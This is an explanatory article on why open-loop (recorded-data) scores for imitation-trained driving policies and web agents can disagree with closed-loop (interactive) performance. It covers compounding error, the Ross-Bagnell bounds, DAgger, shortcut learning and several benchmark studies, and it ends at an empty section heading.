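# Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation of imitation-trained driving and agent policies

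## What the two kinds of test measure

In machine learning, a policy is a trained model that turns observations into actions. A driving policy takes in camera images and outputs a steering angle or a short planned path. A web agent's policy takes in a page and an instruction such as "book me a flight" and outputs a click or typed text. Many policies are imitation-trained, which means engineers record an expert, usually a person, and fit a model to reproduce the recorded actions.

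Researchers test an imitation-trained policy in one of two ways. In open-loop evaluation, they run it on recorded situations and compare its output with what the expert did. The output never changes what the policy receives next. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy acts in a simulator, on a test copy of a website or in the real world, and each action affects the next observation. The two tests can give very different results for the same policy. Driving researchers have studied this disagreement since at least 2018, and people who build web, phone and computer agents now encounter a similar one.

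### Learning from recordings

Imitation training is old by the standards of the field. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) traces its use in driving to ALVINN, Dean Pomerleau's small neural network. ALVINN learned to predict the steering-wheel angle from camera and radar images and kept a test vehicle in its lane on public roads.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, used a more recent form of the recipe. They recorded up to 80 hours of driving in a simulated town. (Their expert was a program with access to the exact map, a common stand-in for a human driver in simulation.) Each entry in the recording holds a camera image o, a navigation command c such as "turn left at the next intersection", and the action a that the driver took, here the steering angle. Training then looks for the network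 parameters θ that make this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ ℓ( F(oᵢ, cᵢ, θ), aᵢ )

F is the network and ℓ is a penalty for differing from the recorded action, usually the squared difference. If the driver steered 0.10 and the network outputs 0.25, that entry adds 0.15², or 0.0225. The formula does not include where the car ends up.

Recordings for web agents look much the same. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) recorded crowdworkers carrying out 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, with an average of 7.3 actions per task. Each recorded step includes the page, the element the worker acted on and the operation (click, type or select). *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for whole desktop computers and collected 22,625 tasks averaging 18.6 steps. A raw desktop recording can contain thousands of mouse movements and key presses, so the OpenCUA software merges these into a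 short list of meaningful actions and pairs each one with the screen just before it.

Many agents are general language models that work from a written prompt and have not been trained on demonstrations of the task. Researchers still score them against recorded human actions, so the questions about the test apply to them too.

### One street, tested twice

Suppose a recording shows a car travelling at 8 metres per second towards a delivery van parked partly in its lane. The human driver slows slightly and steers left, and three seconds later the car is 22.8 metres further on and half a metre to the left. Given the same camera images, a policy plans to continue straight at the same speed, which would put the car 24.0 metres ahead in the same time.

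In open-loop evaluation, software measures how far the policy's planned path is from the recorded one, then discards the plan. The next camera image comes from the recording, so the car is back where the human driver put it, travelling at the human's speed and already moving clear of the van. The policy therefore starts its next plan from a good position, however poor the last one was.

In closed-loop evaluation, a simulator drives the car along the first part of the plan, then renders the street from the car's new position. The van is now a little closer and more directly ahead than it ever was in the recording, and the policy has to plan from there. It may correct itself, scrape the van, or brake late and stay stuck behind it. Each executed action changes the next observation, so planning errors accumulate (*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, 2026).

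In a closed-loop test, algorithms typically control the other road users as well. *DriveE2E* (2025) describes a hybrid in which the simulator generates the tested car's view while every other vehicle repeats its recorded motion. In this setup, called non-reactive simulation, the policy's actions affect what it sees next, but a car behind it will not brake if the tested car stops suddenly.

### One flight, booked twice

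Suppose an agent is told to book the cheapest flight from Zurich to Lisbon on 12 March. The person in the recorded demonstration did this in eight steps: enter the origin, enter the destination, open the calendar, pick the date, press search, sort by price, choose the top result, and press continue.

In an open-loop test of a software agent, also called a static agent test, the agent receives the recorded page for one step and the list of actions the person had taken so far. Its next action is scored on whether it matches the recorded one. Deng and colleagues score every step this way, always with the true history. If the person chose 12 March at step four and the agent picks 13 March, the agent loses only that step, because the page at step five still shows 12 March.

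In an interactive, closed-loop agent test, if the agent selects the 13th by mistake, the website searches for flights on that date. Even if every later click is correct, the agent can still buy the wrong ticket unless it notices the date and goes back.

### The scores

Displacement error, often written L2, is the straight-line distance in metres between the planned and the recorded position at a given moment. Driving papers commonly report it at 1, 2 and 3 seconds ahead. In the street scene, the plan is 1.2 metres too far forward and 0.5 metres too far right at three seconds, so the error is √(1.2² + 0.5²) = 1.3 metres. If the errors at one and two seconds are 0.2 and 0.6 metres, the three errors average 0.7 metres. Some papers use "3 seconds" to mean the error at that instant and others the average up to it, so the same plan could be reported as 1.3 or 0.7 metres off.

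The same 1.3-metre error can be harmless or cause a collision. A plan that passes half a metre closer to the van than the recorded driver did will miss it if the driver left 90 centimetres, but hit it if the driver left 40. Open-loop studies therefore often add a collision rate, the share of plans that would overlap another road user's recorded position. Four overlaps in 1,000 scenes give a rate of 0.4%. In closed loop, the collision rate is based on crashes in the simulator, so five crashes in 25 trips give a rate of 20%. The two rates are not comparable, because the first is per plan, which covers only a few seconds, and the second is per journey.

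Closed-loop tests can also measure things that have no open-loop counterpart. The leaderboard of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for infractions, so a car that finishes 80% of its route with a factor of 0.85 scores 0.68. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, compares two planners whose driving scores differed by only 0.02. One drove more aggressively, and the other committed proportionally fewer infractions. Open-loop replay could not have shown that trade-off because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

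The basic open-loop measure for agents is step accuracy, the share of single actions that match the recording. An agent that matches seven of the eight booking steps has a step accuracy of 87.5%. Across several tasks, the figure also depends on how the steps are averaged. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) finds that most papers average within each task first. If an agent matches all four steps of a short task and five of the ten steps of a long one, averaging by task gives 75%, while pooling all fourteen steps gives 64%.

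Task success rate is the share of whole tasks completed. An interactive test measures it by outcome, so an agent that produces 30 correct tickets from 100 requests scores 30%. Static tests can only approximate it, using the strict rule that a task counts as done when every step matches the recorded demonstration. In Deng and colleagues' 2023 experiments, the model with the highest step accuracy matched 52.0% of steps on new tasks from familiar websites, but only 5.2% of whole tasks.

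### What each test costs

Open-loop evaluation became the usual test for practical reasons. Codevilla and colleagues point out that few researchers can put a fleet of cars on the road, and that scoring a model against a fixed, labelled dataset was already standard practice in computer vision. The data come from real streets, the test needs no simulator, and two laboratories running the same model on the same data should get the same score. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes open-loop testing as inexpensive and reproducible, but treats the scores as auxiliary indicators rather than final evidence of driving quality.

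Closed-loop driving tests are expensive, and their results vary a good deal from run to run. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives these as the reasons researchers keep looking for open-loop substitutes. One family of substitutes scores each plan by simulating a few seconds of its outcome. Simulated streets also differ from real ones, a gap that *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists among the main weaknesses of simulation. Recorded footage needs further work before it can serve as a simulator. *WorkIng* contains real highway footage and simulated scenes, and only the simulated scenes could support a closed-loop test.

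Interactive testing also takes agent researchers a lot of work. Wang and colleagues built a static benchmark because OSWorld, an interactive test on working desktop software, takes substantial effort to set up and run. Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) ran agents on live websites for *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, and a person had to watch every run in case the agent placed an order or edited somebody's profile. The researchers also had to move the dates in flight tasks forward and replace tasks that website changes had broken.

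A sandboxed copy of a website avoids most of these problems. Researchers can reset it before each run, as *Why Generate a Click?* (2026) did in its tests on WebArena, a set of working replica sites. But someone has to build each copy, and WebArena covers only a handful of sites, while Mind2Web recorded 137.

### Two meanings of "offline"

Many papers use "offline" and "online" for what driving researchers call open-loop and closed-loop. These terms cause little confusion in driving, but they can mislead in agent papers, where "offline" can mean either a recorded trajectory or a sandboxed website with no internet connection that still responds to clicks.

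*WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) classes both WebArena and Mind2Web as offline and reserves "online" for live websites. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists WebArena as an online environment and limits "offline" to tests without interaction. *Why Generate a Click?* uses the terms in the same way as *Agentic Environment Engineering*. Live benchmarks such as Online-Mind2Web, from *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), are online under both definitions.

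| What the agent works on | Example | Do clicks change the page? | Label in Dong and colleagues | Label in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded pages | Mind2Web | No | Offline | Offline | Open loop |
| Sandboxed copy of a site | WebArena | Yes | Offline | Online | Closed loop |
| Live site | Online-Mind2Web | Yes | Online | Online, by its definition | Closed loop |

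The important column is the third, which Dong and colleagues record separately under the heading "interactive". WebArena and Mind2Web differ in that column.

### Three possible faults

An open-loop score can mislead because errors never accumulate in the test, because the policy relies on a shortcut, or because the test counts only the recorded answer as correct.

Driving researchers' first objection to open-loop tests is usually that they miss how errors accumulate. Tampuu and colleagues explain that if the expert always drove near the centre of the lane, the model has no examples of getting back from the edge. Once the model drifts, its camera view stops resembling the training data, a mismatch known as distribution shift. Its steering then gets worse and it drifts further, which is called compounding error. An open-loop test returns the car to the expert's path at every frame, so errors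 cannot compound. Codevilla and colleagues compared two models with similar prediction error and found that one crashed in every trial while the other completed most of them.

A shortcut is an input pattern that predicts the recorded action without the understanding the test is meant to measure. The best-known shortcut in driving is the ego state, which is the tested car's own speed, acceleration and turning rate. The plan in the street scene needs only the ego state and no camera, because 24.0 metres in three seconds is simply 8 metres per second carried forward. On an empty road, the same plan would have been almost perfect. Agent recordings can also contain shortcuts. A screenshot from the instant of a click may already show the mouse pointer on the correct button, so Wang and colleagues used an earlier frame, from before the pointer began to move.

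Comparing a policy with a single recorded answer can mark valid alternatives as wrong. A person can book the same flight by sorting on price or by filtering, and can pass the same van a second earlier or later. In Mind2Web, a task fails as soon as the agent takes an action that is not in the recording. When Zheng and colleagues tested one agent on 90 tasks both ways, it matched the whole recording in 3.3% of them and completed 37.8% on the live sites.

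Sager and colleagues treat whole-task success on a recording as a lower bound on live success. This holds as long as the website behaves as it did on the day of the recording, since an agent that matches every step would then finish the task live as well. Step accuracy and displacement error do not give a lower bound. They can make a policy look better than it is, because errors do not accumulate during the test and the policy can score well by using shortcuts. They can also make it look worse, because only one answer is accepted. It is impossible to tell from the score alone which effect is larger.

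## Why a small prediction error can still mean bad driving

An open-loop score measures a policy's error on recorded frames, so it does not show whether the policy would steer back on course after a mistake or drift into a wall.

### Half a degree off course

Suppose a policy drives along a straight road at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and always points the car half a degree too far to the right. Each second the car moves 15 × sin 0.5° = 0.13 metres sideways. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so its wheels reach the line after about six and a half seconds.

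Now suppose the policy has the same half-degree error but also responds to the car's position in the lane, removing half of the offset once a second. Just before the first three corrections, the offset is 0.13, 0.20 and 0.23 metres. It never exceeds 0.13 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 0.26 metres, so the car stays in its lane.

A third policy was trained only on views from the centre of the lane, and its steering gets worse as the car strays, so it is the only one of the three whose errors compound. If its existing offset grows by 30% each second, on top of the new 0.13 metres, the car crosses the line during the fifth second.

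| Seconds | Corrects half its offset | Never corrects | Steers worse as it strays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 m | 0.13 m | 0.13 m |
| 3 | 0.23 m | 0.39 m | 0.52 m |
| 5 | 0.25 m | 0.65 m | 1.18 m |
| 10 | 0.26 m | 1.31 m | 5.58 m |

All three policies would have the same steering error on a recording of good driving, because the recorded car is in the centre of the lane in every frame, where each policy's steering is off by half a degree.

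### The eT² bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the harm from prediction errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restated the result and proposed a remedy.

Suppose a task has T steps, and each step receives a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). In the states the expert visits, the policy chooses a different action from the expert with probability e. An open-loop test estimates e.

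Until its first mistake, the policy is in the same states as the expert, so its chance of making that first mistake at any given step is at most e. After the mistake there is no guarantee. The policy may be somewhere the recordings never went, and it may pay the full cost of 1 at every step from then on. A first mistake at step one can therefore cost T, a first mistake at step two can cost T − 1, and so on. Adding these up gives

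e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = eT(T + 1)/2,

which is of order eT². Ross and colleagues write the bound as J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²e, where J is the expected total cost, π is the policy and π* is the expert.

With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound T²e is 100, which allows the policy to be in trouble at every step of a 100-step task. 99% accuracy on the expert's states therefore guarantees nothing. The expected number of steps in trouble is lower than the bound because many runs go well for a long time. The chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. On average, a policy spends 37.2 of the 100 steps in trouble if it never recovers from its first mistake, and one step if it always recovers immediately.

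The quadratic growth is easier to see with a smaller error rate. If e = 0.001 and the policy never recovers, it spends 4.9 steps in trouble in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task, so doubling the task's length almost quadruples the number of steps in trouble.

Some recovery by luck does not help much. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the item before. Given the correct previous item, it is wrong with probability e. When it has to work from its own previous output, the expected number of mistakes is

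T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1))/(4e) + 1/2.

This formula applies to a sequence of two-valued items in which one slip flips every item that follows until another slip flips them back. For e = 0.01 and T = 100, it gives 28.7 mistakes, compared with one when the inputs are always correct.

Suppose instead that e is the policy's error rate in the states it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most uTe, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Their proof starts with the expert driving the whole way, then hands over one more step at a time to the policy. Each of the T handovers adds at most u times the chance that the policy and the expert disagree at that step.

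With e = 0.01, T = 100 and u = 1, the bound is 1 instead of 100. But u is small only if the expert could have recovered from the mistake within a few steps. If one steering mistake takes the car off a bridge, u is close to T and the bound is again close to 100.

### DAgger

To get a low error rate in the states a policy reaches itself, researchers need to know what the expert would do there. Ross and colleagues' method for collecting this is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

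1. The expert performs the task, and researchers train a policy on the recording.
2. The policy performs the task. For each state it reaches, the expert supplies the action they would have taken.
3. Researchers add these new examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole set.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the early rounds, the expert can take over for some steps. Otherwise, a poor first policy may fill the dataset with situations that a better policy would never get into.

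Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space, so a kart that leaves the track falls off. A policy trained only on a person's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were much alike and contained few recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 examples each, the kart no longer fell off. In a Super Mario game, the policy trained only on recordings often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the recordings had no examples of getting unstuck.

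"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" also tests DAgger on handwriting recognition, where the model reads a word letter by letter and uses its previous prediction as an input. DAgger raised accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%. The image of the next letter is the same whatever the model predicted before, so a mistake changes only a small part of the model's input, whereas a driving mistake changes the whole view.

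DAgger is still in use. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) applied a version of it to SimLingo, a camera-based driving model trained on recordings. They first measured the distribution shift using time to collision, an estimate of how many seconds remain before an impact. Short times to collision were far more common when SimLingo drove in simulation than in its training data, and collisions accounted for roughly 80% of its failed routes. After the DAgger training, its success rate rose by 6.2 percentage points on Bench2Drive, a set of short simulated routes, and its driving score on a benchmark of much longer routes rose from 22 to 44.

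An expert's advice can also be poor in situations the expert would have avoided. Zhong and colleagues checked the plans a widely used expert program gave for the moments before SimLingo's collisions. About 30% of them would still have ended in a collision, often because the program braked on a fixed path when it needed to steer around the other car. They therefore let the program consider other paths and checked each plan in a short simulation before training on it.

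DAgger also needs an expert to be available during training, which is expensive when the expert is a person. Tampuu and colleagues describe cheaper ways to get examples of recovery. Engineers can mount extra cameras facing left and right, and label their images with the steering that would bring the car back on course. They can also add noise to the steering while the expert drives, so that the car drifts and the expert has to correct it, but this may be too dangerous on a real road.

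### When the horizon penalty disappears

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that plain training on recordings can avoid one of the two factors of T in the older bound. Those two factors arise because there are T chances to make a first mistake, and each can spoil up to T steps. The newer bound instead uses p, the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in the run. Until the first departure, the policy and the expert are in the same states, so p is the same whichever is driving. The expected loss is at most p × T, which is 1 when p = 0.01 and T = 100.

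To make p small, they train with the log loss, which penalises a policy according to how little probability it gave to the recorded action. Language models learn to predict text with the same loss. Suppose the total reward for a run has a fixed maximum R, such as 1 for reaching the destination. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy then falls short of the expert by no more than

8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

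where n is the number of recorded runs and |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose between. T does not appear in the formula. If every step carries its own reward, R grows in proportion to T, so the penalty is linear rather than quadratic.

The result depends on several conditions. The policy must use the same parameters at every step, as almost all neural networks do. The expert must always act the same way in the same state. If it does not, and every step has its own reward, the number of recordings needed can again grow with T², even with DAgger-style help. The policy must also be able to copy the expert exactly, or the extra factor of T can return.

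Foster and colleagues tested imitation on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, using the same network design for the expert and its imitator so that an exact copy was possible. The gap between expert and imitator did not grow with longer runs. It did grow with length in a task about closing brackets in the right order, and they attribute this to the expert itself becoming more complex.

Imitation-trained driving models often lack information that the expert used to make its decisions. In the CARLA study by Codevilla and colleagues, the expert program had access to the exact position of every car and pedestrian, but the models had only camera images, the car's speed and a navigation command. No amount of training will let a network copy a decision that depends on a pedestrian who does not appear in its camera images.

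### Why steering is harder to copy than button presses

These bounds are based on how often the policy's action differs from the expert's. That works for a game controller with four buttons, but with steering, an angle of 0.1001 counts as an error if the expert chose 0.1000. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a model can learn a simple curve to within about 1/n from n examples and still almost never match it exactly. For continuous actions, e is therefore close to 1 however good the policy is, which makes the bounds useless.

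In some tasks, small copying errors provably grow exponentially, even if the expert is smooth and predictable and disturbances die away by themselves. For any smooth, deterministic policy learned only from recordings, the error in use over T time steps can be of order 1.05ᵀ times the error on the recordings, up to a ceiling. For T = 100, 1.05ᵀ is about 130. If disturbances do not die away by themselves, the factor can be 2ᵀ, and no training method that uses only the expert's recordings avoids it.

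The proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings because the expert never strays in the one direction where they differ. In a simplified version that tracks only the offset from the path, each step multiplies the offset by 1.1 in one system and by −1.1 in the other. A policy that adds a correction of −1.1 times the offset cancels it in the first system but multiplies it by −2.2 in the second. With no correction, the offset grows in size by a factor of 1.1 per step in both. Recordings of an expert who is always exactly on the path cannot show which system the policy is in.

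Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a simulated system designed to have this problem. As training went on, the policies' error on held-out recordings fell, but their error when controlling the system rose. Anyone choosing a policy by its open-loop score would have kept training and made it worse. Random actions did better than all of the learned policies, because the system settles down if left alone. Since the researchers made the system difficult on purpose, the experiment shows that the two scores can move in opposite directions, but not how often they do in driving.

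In the same experiment, errors did not grow exponentially when the policy chose several actions at once and carried them out without using new observations, which robotics researchers call action chunking. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that chunking prevents exponential growth when the system is stable by itself. When the system is not, the paper proves that adding noise to the expert's actions during recording is enough, without consulting the expert again as DAgger does. A car does not return to its lane when nobody steers, so the result about noise seems more relevant to driving. Language agents choose between discrete words and clicks, so the result about exponential growth does not cover them, though their errors may still accumulate.

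### Forty-five models in CARLA

The theory describes worst cases. To find out how well open-loop error predicts driving performance in practice, Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 models and let them drive in the CARLA simulator. The models differed in the amount of training data (0.2 to 80 hours), the cameras, the use of steering noise, network depth and training loss. They tested the models at up to 11 points during training, with 25 trips per test. The models controlled only the steering, while the expert program controlled the throttle and brake.

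The main results come from a town and weather that were not in the training data. For each open-loop measure, the researchers dropped the worst-scoring half of the models, then calculated the measure's correlation with the share of trips completed. The table gives the size of each correlation, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Open-loop measure | Frames used for the test | Correlation with success |
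|---|---|---|
| Squared steering error | Forward camera | 0.39 |
| Squared steering error | Forward camera, with steering noise | 0.54 |
| Squared steering error | Forward and side cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute steering error | Forward camera | 0.61 |
| Relative error above a threshold | Forward camera | 0.64 |
| Quantised error (left, straight or right) | Forward camera | 0.65 |

The first row is the usual test. Its correlation of 0.39 means that squared error accounts for only 0.39² = 15% of the variation in success. With the side cameras, the share rises to 59%. For comparison, the correlation between two closed-loop measures, the success rate and the distance driven between infractions, was 0.77.

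Dropping the worse half of the models usually lowers correlations like these, because very bad models tend to do badly on every measure. The choice still makes sense, since researchers rarely need help telling a very bad model from a decent one. But the worse half was chosen separately for each measure, so the rows do not all describe the same models. Many of the data points are also the same model at different stages of training, so the evidence is weaker than the number of points suggests.

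In the new town, two models had the same squared error of 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%. Adding steering noise to the training data of one single-camera model raised its error from 0.0066 to 0.0077, but also raised its success rate from 4% to 20%. Each test had only 25 trips, so 4% is a single trip and small differences could be due to chance, but a gap between one trip and fourteen is unlikely to be.

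Codevilla and colleagues also examined why one of the two models with similar prediction error crashed every time and the other seldom did. The crashing model was trained on the forward camera with a squared-error loss, and the better one on three cameras with an absolute-error loss. When plotted, both models' steering predictions were often slightly different from the expert's steering, and neither model looked obviously worse. But the crashing model made one large error in a turn. When it drove, it could go straight for a while, but it usually crashed because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

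An average error can easily hide a serious mistake that lasts only a few frames. Suppose a turn takes up 20 frames out of 1,000, and a model's steering is off by 0.3 in all 20. That adds 0.3² × 20/1,000 = 0.0018 to the mean squared error. A second model that wobbles by about 0.042 in every frame adds the same amount. The wobble may be harmless if it goes left as often as right, but the first model misses the turn.

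Accumulated small errors do not fully explain these crashes. The researchers had expected accumulation to matter, and one of their measures added up the steering errors over several frames so that a steady pull to one side would count for more than a wobble. But this measure did not correlate with success any better. Missed turns may explain part of this, since a brief error at a junction can end a trip before any slow drift does.

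In real footage, too, models with similar overall accuracy can differ much more on turns. Codevilla and colleagues tested how well models could predict from dashboard videos whether a human driver would accelerate, brake, turn left or turn right. The best model was right in 83.3% of cases and the worst in 78.0%. On turns alone, the figures were 50.7% and 32.4%. None of these models drove a car, so we can't tell from this study whether the one that predicted turns better would also have driven better.

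The choice of error measure matters to anyone who still has to choose a model from recordings. In 12 comparisons between versions of a model, choosing the version with the lowest squared error found the best driver in six, while choosing by the relative error measure found it in ten.

### Testing on frames from off the path

Changing the frames improved the correlation more than changing the error measure did. The side cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images looked as if the car had turned away from the road. The correct response is to steer back, so a policy that has not learned to do this gets a large error.

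In terms of the bounds, ordinary validation frames measure e in the expert's states, while driving depends on e in the states the policy itself reaches. Frames from side cameras or noisy driving are closer to those states. The three half-degree policies have identical errors in the centre of the lane, but a frame taken half a metre to the right would show a difference, because only one would steer back.

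This is still an open-loop test. Testers have to choose in advance which wrong positions to include, and a policy may fail in others. A camera turned by 30 degrees also does not show what the road looks like after the car has cut a corner or stopped halfway through a junction.

### Newer planners

The 2018 models only steered, but the same mismatch appears in newer systems that plan a whole path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compares the displacement errors of seven planners with their driving scores in CARLA. UniAD had the smallest error, 0.73 metres, but the second-lowest driving score, 37.7. Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 metres and the highest score, 65.9. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and score, although the figures in its table give −0.14. Seven planners are too few to distinguish either correlation from zero or to rule out a moderate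 relationship.

In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the growth of the error directly. They rebuilt real streets as 3D scenes and checked that UniAD and two other planners had almost the same open-loop error on the rebuilt images as on the real ones. When they then let UniAD drive in these scenes, its displacement error was much larger than in the open-loop test, and the gap widened the further ahead they measured. Since the rebuilt images had made little difference, they attribute the gap to compounding error.

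Compounding errors may not explain the whole gap between open-loop and closed-loop results in every benchmark. Guan and colleagues point out that a closed-loop score also depends on the controller that turns a planned path into steering and braking, and on the simulator's model of how the car moves. A good plan can fail because the controller follows it badly, and an open-loop test would not detect that either.

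## Planners that see only the car's own motion

A policy can also get a low open-loop error without learning anything about the road, because a car's position in three seconds depends mostly on how it is moving now.

### Three seconds at constant speed

Suppose a driver travelling at 10 metres per second is slowing by 0.5 metres per second every second. A planner that uses only the current speed and treats it as constant will place the car ½ × 0.5 × t² metres too far ahead after t seconds. That is 0.25 metres after one second, 1.00 after two and 2.25 after three, or 1.17 metres on average. If the planner also uses the acceleration, and the driver keeps slowing at the same rate, the error is zero.

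The turning rate helps in the same way on bends. At 10 metres per second, a car on a bend with a 200-metre radius moves about 2.25 metres sideways in three seconds. A planner given the turning rate can continue the arc without detecting the lane markings.

Ego state does not help when the driver is about to do something new. If a traffic light changes and the driver starts braking one second from now, at 3 metres per second squared, then three seconds from now the car will be 6 metres short of where it would have been at constant speed. A camera could have shown the light, but if such moments are rare in the recordings, they have little effect on the average error.

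The averaging rule can reduce their weight even further. Most of the results below come from nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 twenty-second scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. Each plan has six positions, half a second apart. Papers measure the error either at one, two and three seconds (the endpoint rule) or averaged up to each of those times (the time-averaged rule), then average the three figures.

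Time-averaging counts the early positions several times. *MOVER* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the weights for the six positions as 11, 11, 5, 5, 2 and 2 out of 36, so the first second makes up 61% of the score. When the driver eases off, the constant-speed planner's error is 1.17 metres under the endpoint rule but 0.52 metres under the time-averaged one. For the camera-based planner UniAD, *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) reports an error of 1.03 metres under the endpoint rule and 0.69 metres under the time-averaged one.

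### Policies that copy the past

Years before anyone tried this on nuScenes, researchers had found that imitation-trained policies drive worse when they can see their own past.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a policy whose camera view includes the dashboard. An indicator on the dashboard lights up whenever the driver brakes, so in the recordings the light and the braking go together, and the policy learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the policy brakes, and the policy does not brake until the light is on. This is causal confusion: the policy has mistaken an effect of braking for its cause. If engineers mask the dashboard, the same network has to learn from the pedestrian in front of the car instead.

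To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in several simple control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, the action appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. The policy that saw the number predicted the expert's moves on held-out recordings better than the policy that did not, but it scored worse when it played the game.

They also reproduce results from an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V that compared two driving policies of the same design, only one of which received the car's recent path. The policy with the path did better on held-out recordings, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). But when the two drove, the policy with the path covered only 54% of the distance the other did and needed more than twice as many interventions. It also had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision figures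 varied widely.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a similar fault, involving only the car's speed, in driving policies tested in CARLA. A policy needs the car's speed to choose whether to accelerate or brake. But in recordings, a car that is stopped at one moment is nearly always still stopped at the next, so the policy learns to apply no throttle at low speed. The car then stops too often and has trouble setting off again. They call this the inertia problem.

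A trip counted as an inertia failure if, when time ran out, the car had been still with no throttle for at least eight seconds. The share of these failures rose as the training data grew from 2 hours to 100. The added data was more driving of the same kind, so it included more waiting at lights, which strengthened the false rule that a stopped car should stay stopped.

To make the network depend less on the speed input, Codevilla and colleagues also trained it to estimate the car's speed from the image. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. It hardly changed in moderate traffic (54% to 56%), and some cars still failed to start moving.

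A policy without a speed input can still infer the car's recent motion from two consecutive camera images. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call a policy that repeats the expert's last action a copycat. If a car waits 30 seconds at a red light, recorded ten times a second, and then pulls away, a copycat predicts 299 of the 300 actions correctly (99.7%), but it would wait at the light forever if it drove the car.

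Wen and colleagues looked for copycat policies in six simulated control tasks, none of which involved driving. They trained policies on pairs of consecutive observations, then measured how well a small network could predict each action from the previous nine. In all six tasks, the policies' actions were easier to predict than the expert's. A walking figure fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same movement instead of bending, and some running figures never started to move. Policies tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward in tasks where their repetitiveness exceeded the expert's by more.

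Testing on held-out recordings will not catch a policy that has learned the false rule of braking when the brake light is on. The light and the braking go together in those recordings too, so the rule still works there.

### A planner with no camera

In 2023, researchers at Baidu tested how well a planner could score on nuScenes with no view of the road at all. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, built AD-MLP, a small network with 21 input numbers:

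- the car's position and heading at four past moments (12 numbers)
- its speed forwards and sideways, and its turning rate (3)
- the corresponding accelerations (3)
- a route command: left, straight or right (3, one of which is 1 and the others 0)

The network has two hidden layers of 512 units and about 283,000 parameters. It outputs the car's position and heading at six future times. The researchers trained it several times with different inputs.

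| Inputs | Average error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past path | 0.97 m | 0.49% |
| Past path, acceleration | 0.49 m | 0.30% |
| Past path, acceleration, speed | 0.35 m | 0.23% |
| Past path, acceleration, speed, route command | 0.29 m | 0.19% |
| VAD, a camera-based planner that also receives ego state | 0.37 m | 0.14% |

With all 21 inputs, AD-MLP's error was about a fifth lower than VAD's. VAD had the lower collision rate, but Zhai and colleagues note that the difference is only two or three of 4,819 test samples. The collision check was also so coarse, dividing the street into half-metre squares, that it counted about 2% of the human drivers' own paths as collisions, although none of the drivers had hit anything.

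The same comparison lists UniAD's endpoint error, 1.03 metres, beside AD-MLP's time-averaged error, which is less than a third as large. When both planners' figures are time-averaged, UniAD's error is 0.69 metres and its collision rate is 0.12%. AD-MLP's error is still less than half of UniAD's, but UniAD has fewer collisions.

Zhai and colleagues built AD-MLP as a trivial baseline, an intentionally incapable policy that shows how much of a score requires no skill. They call it an "impractical toy" and do not propose it for actual driving. AD-MLP cannot see pedestrians, so none of its score comes from deliberately avoiding them.

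### A route command computed from the answer

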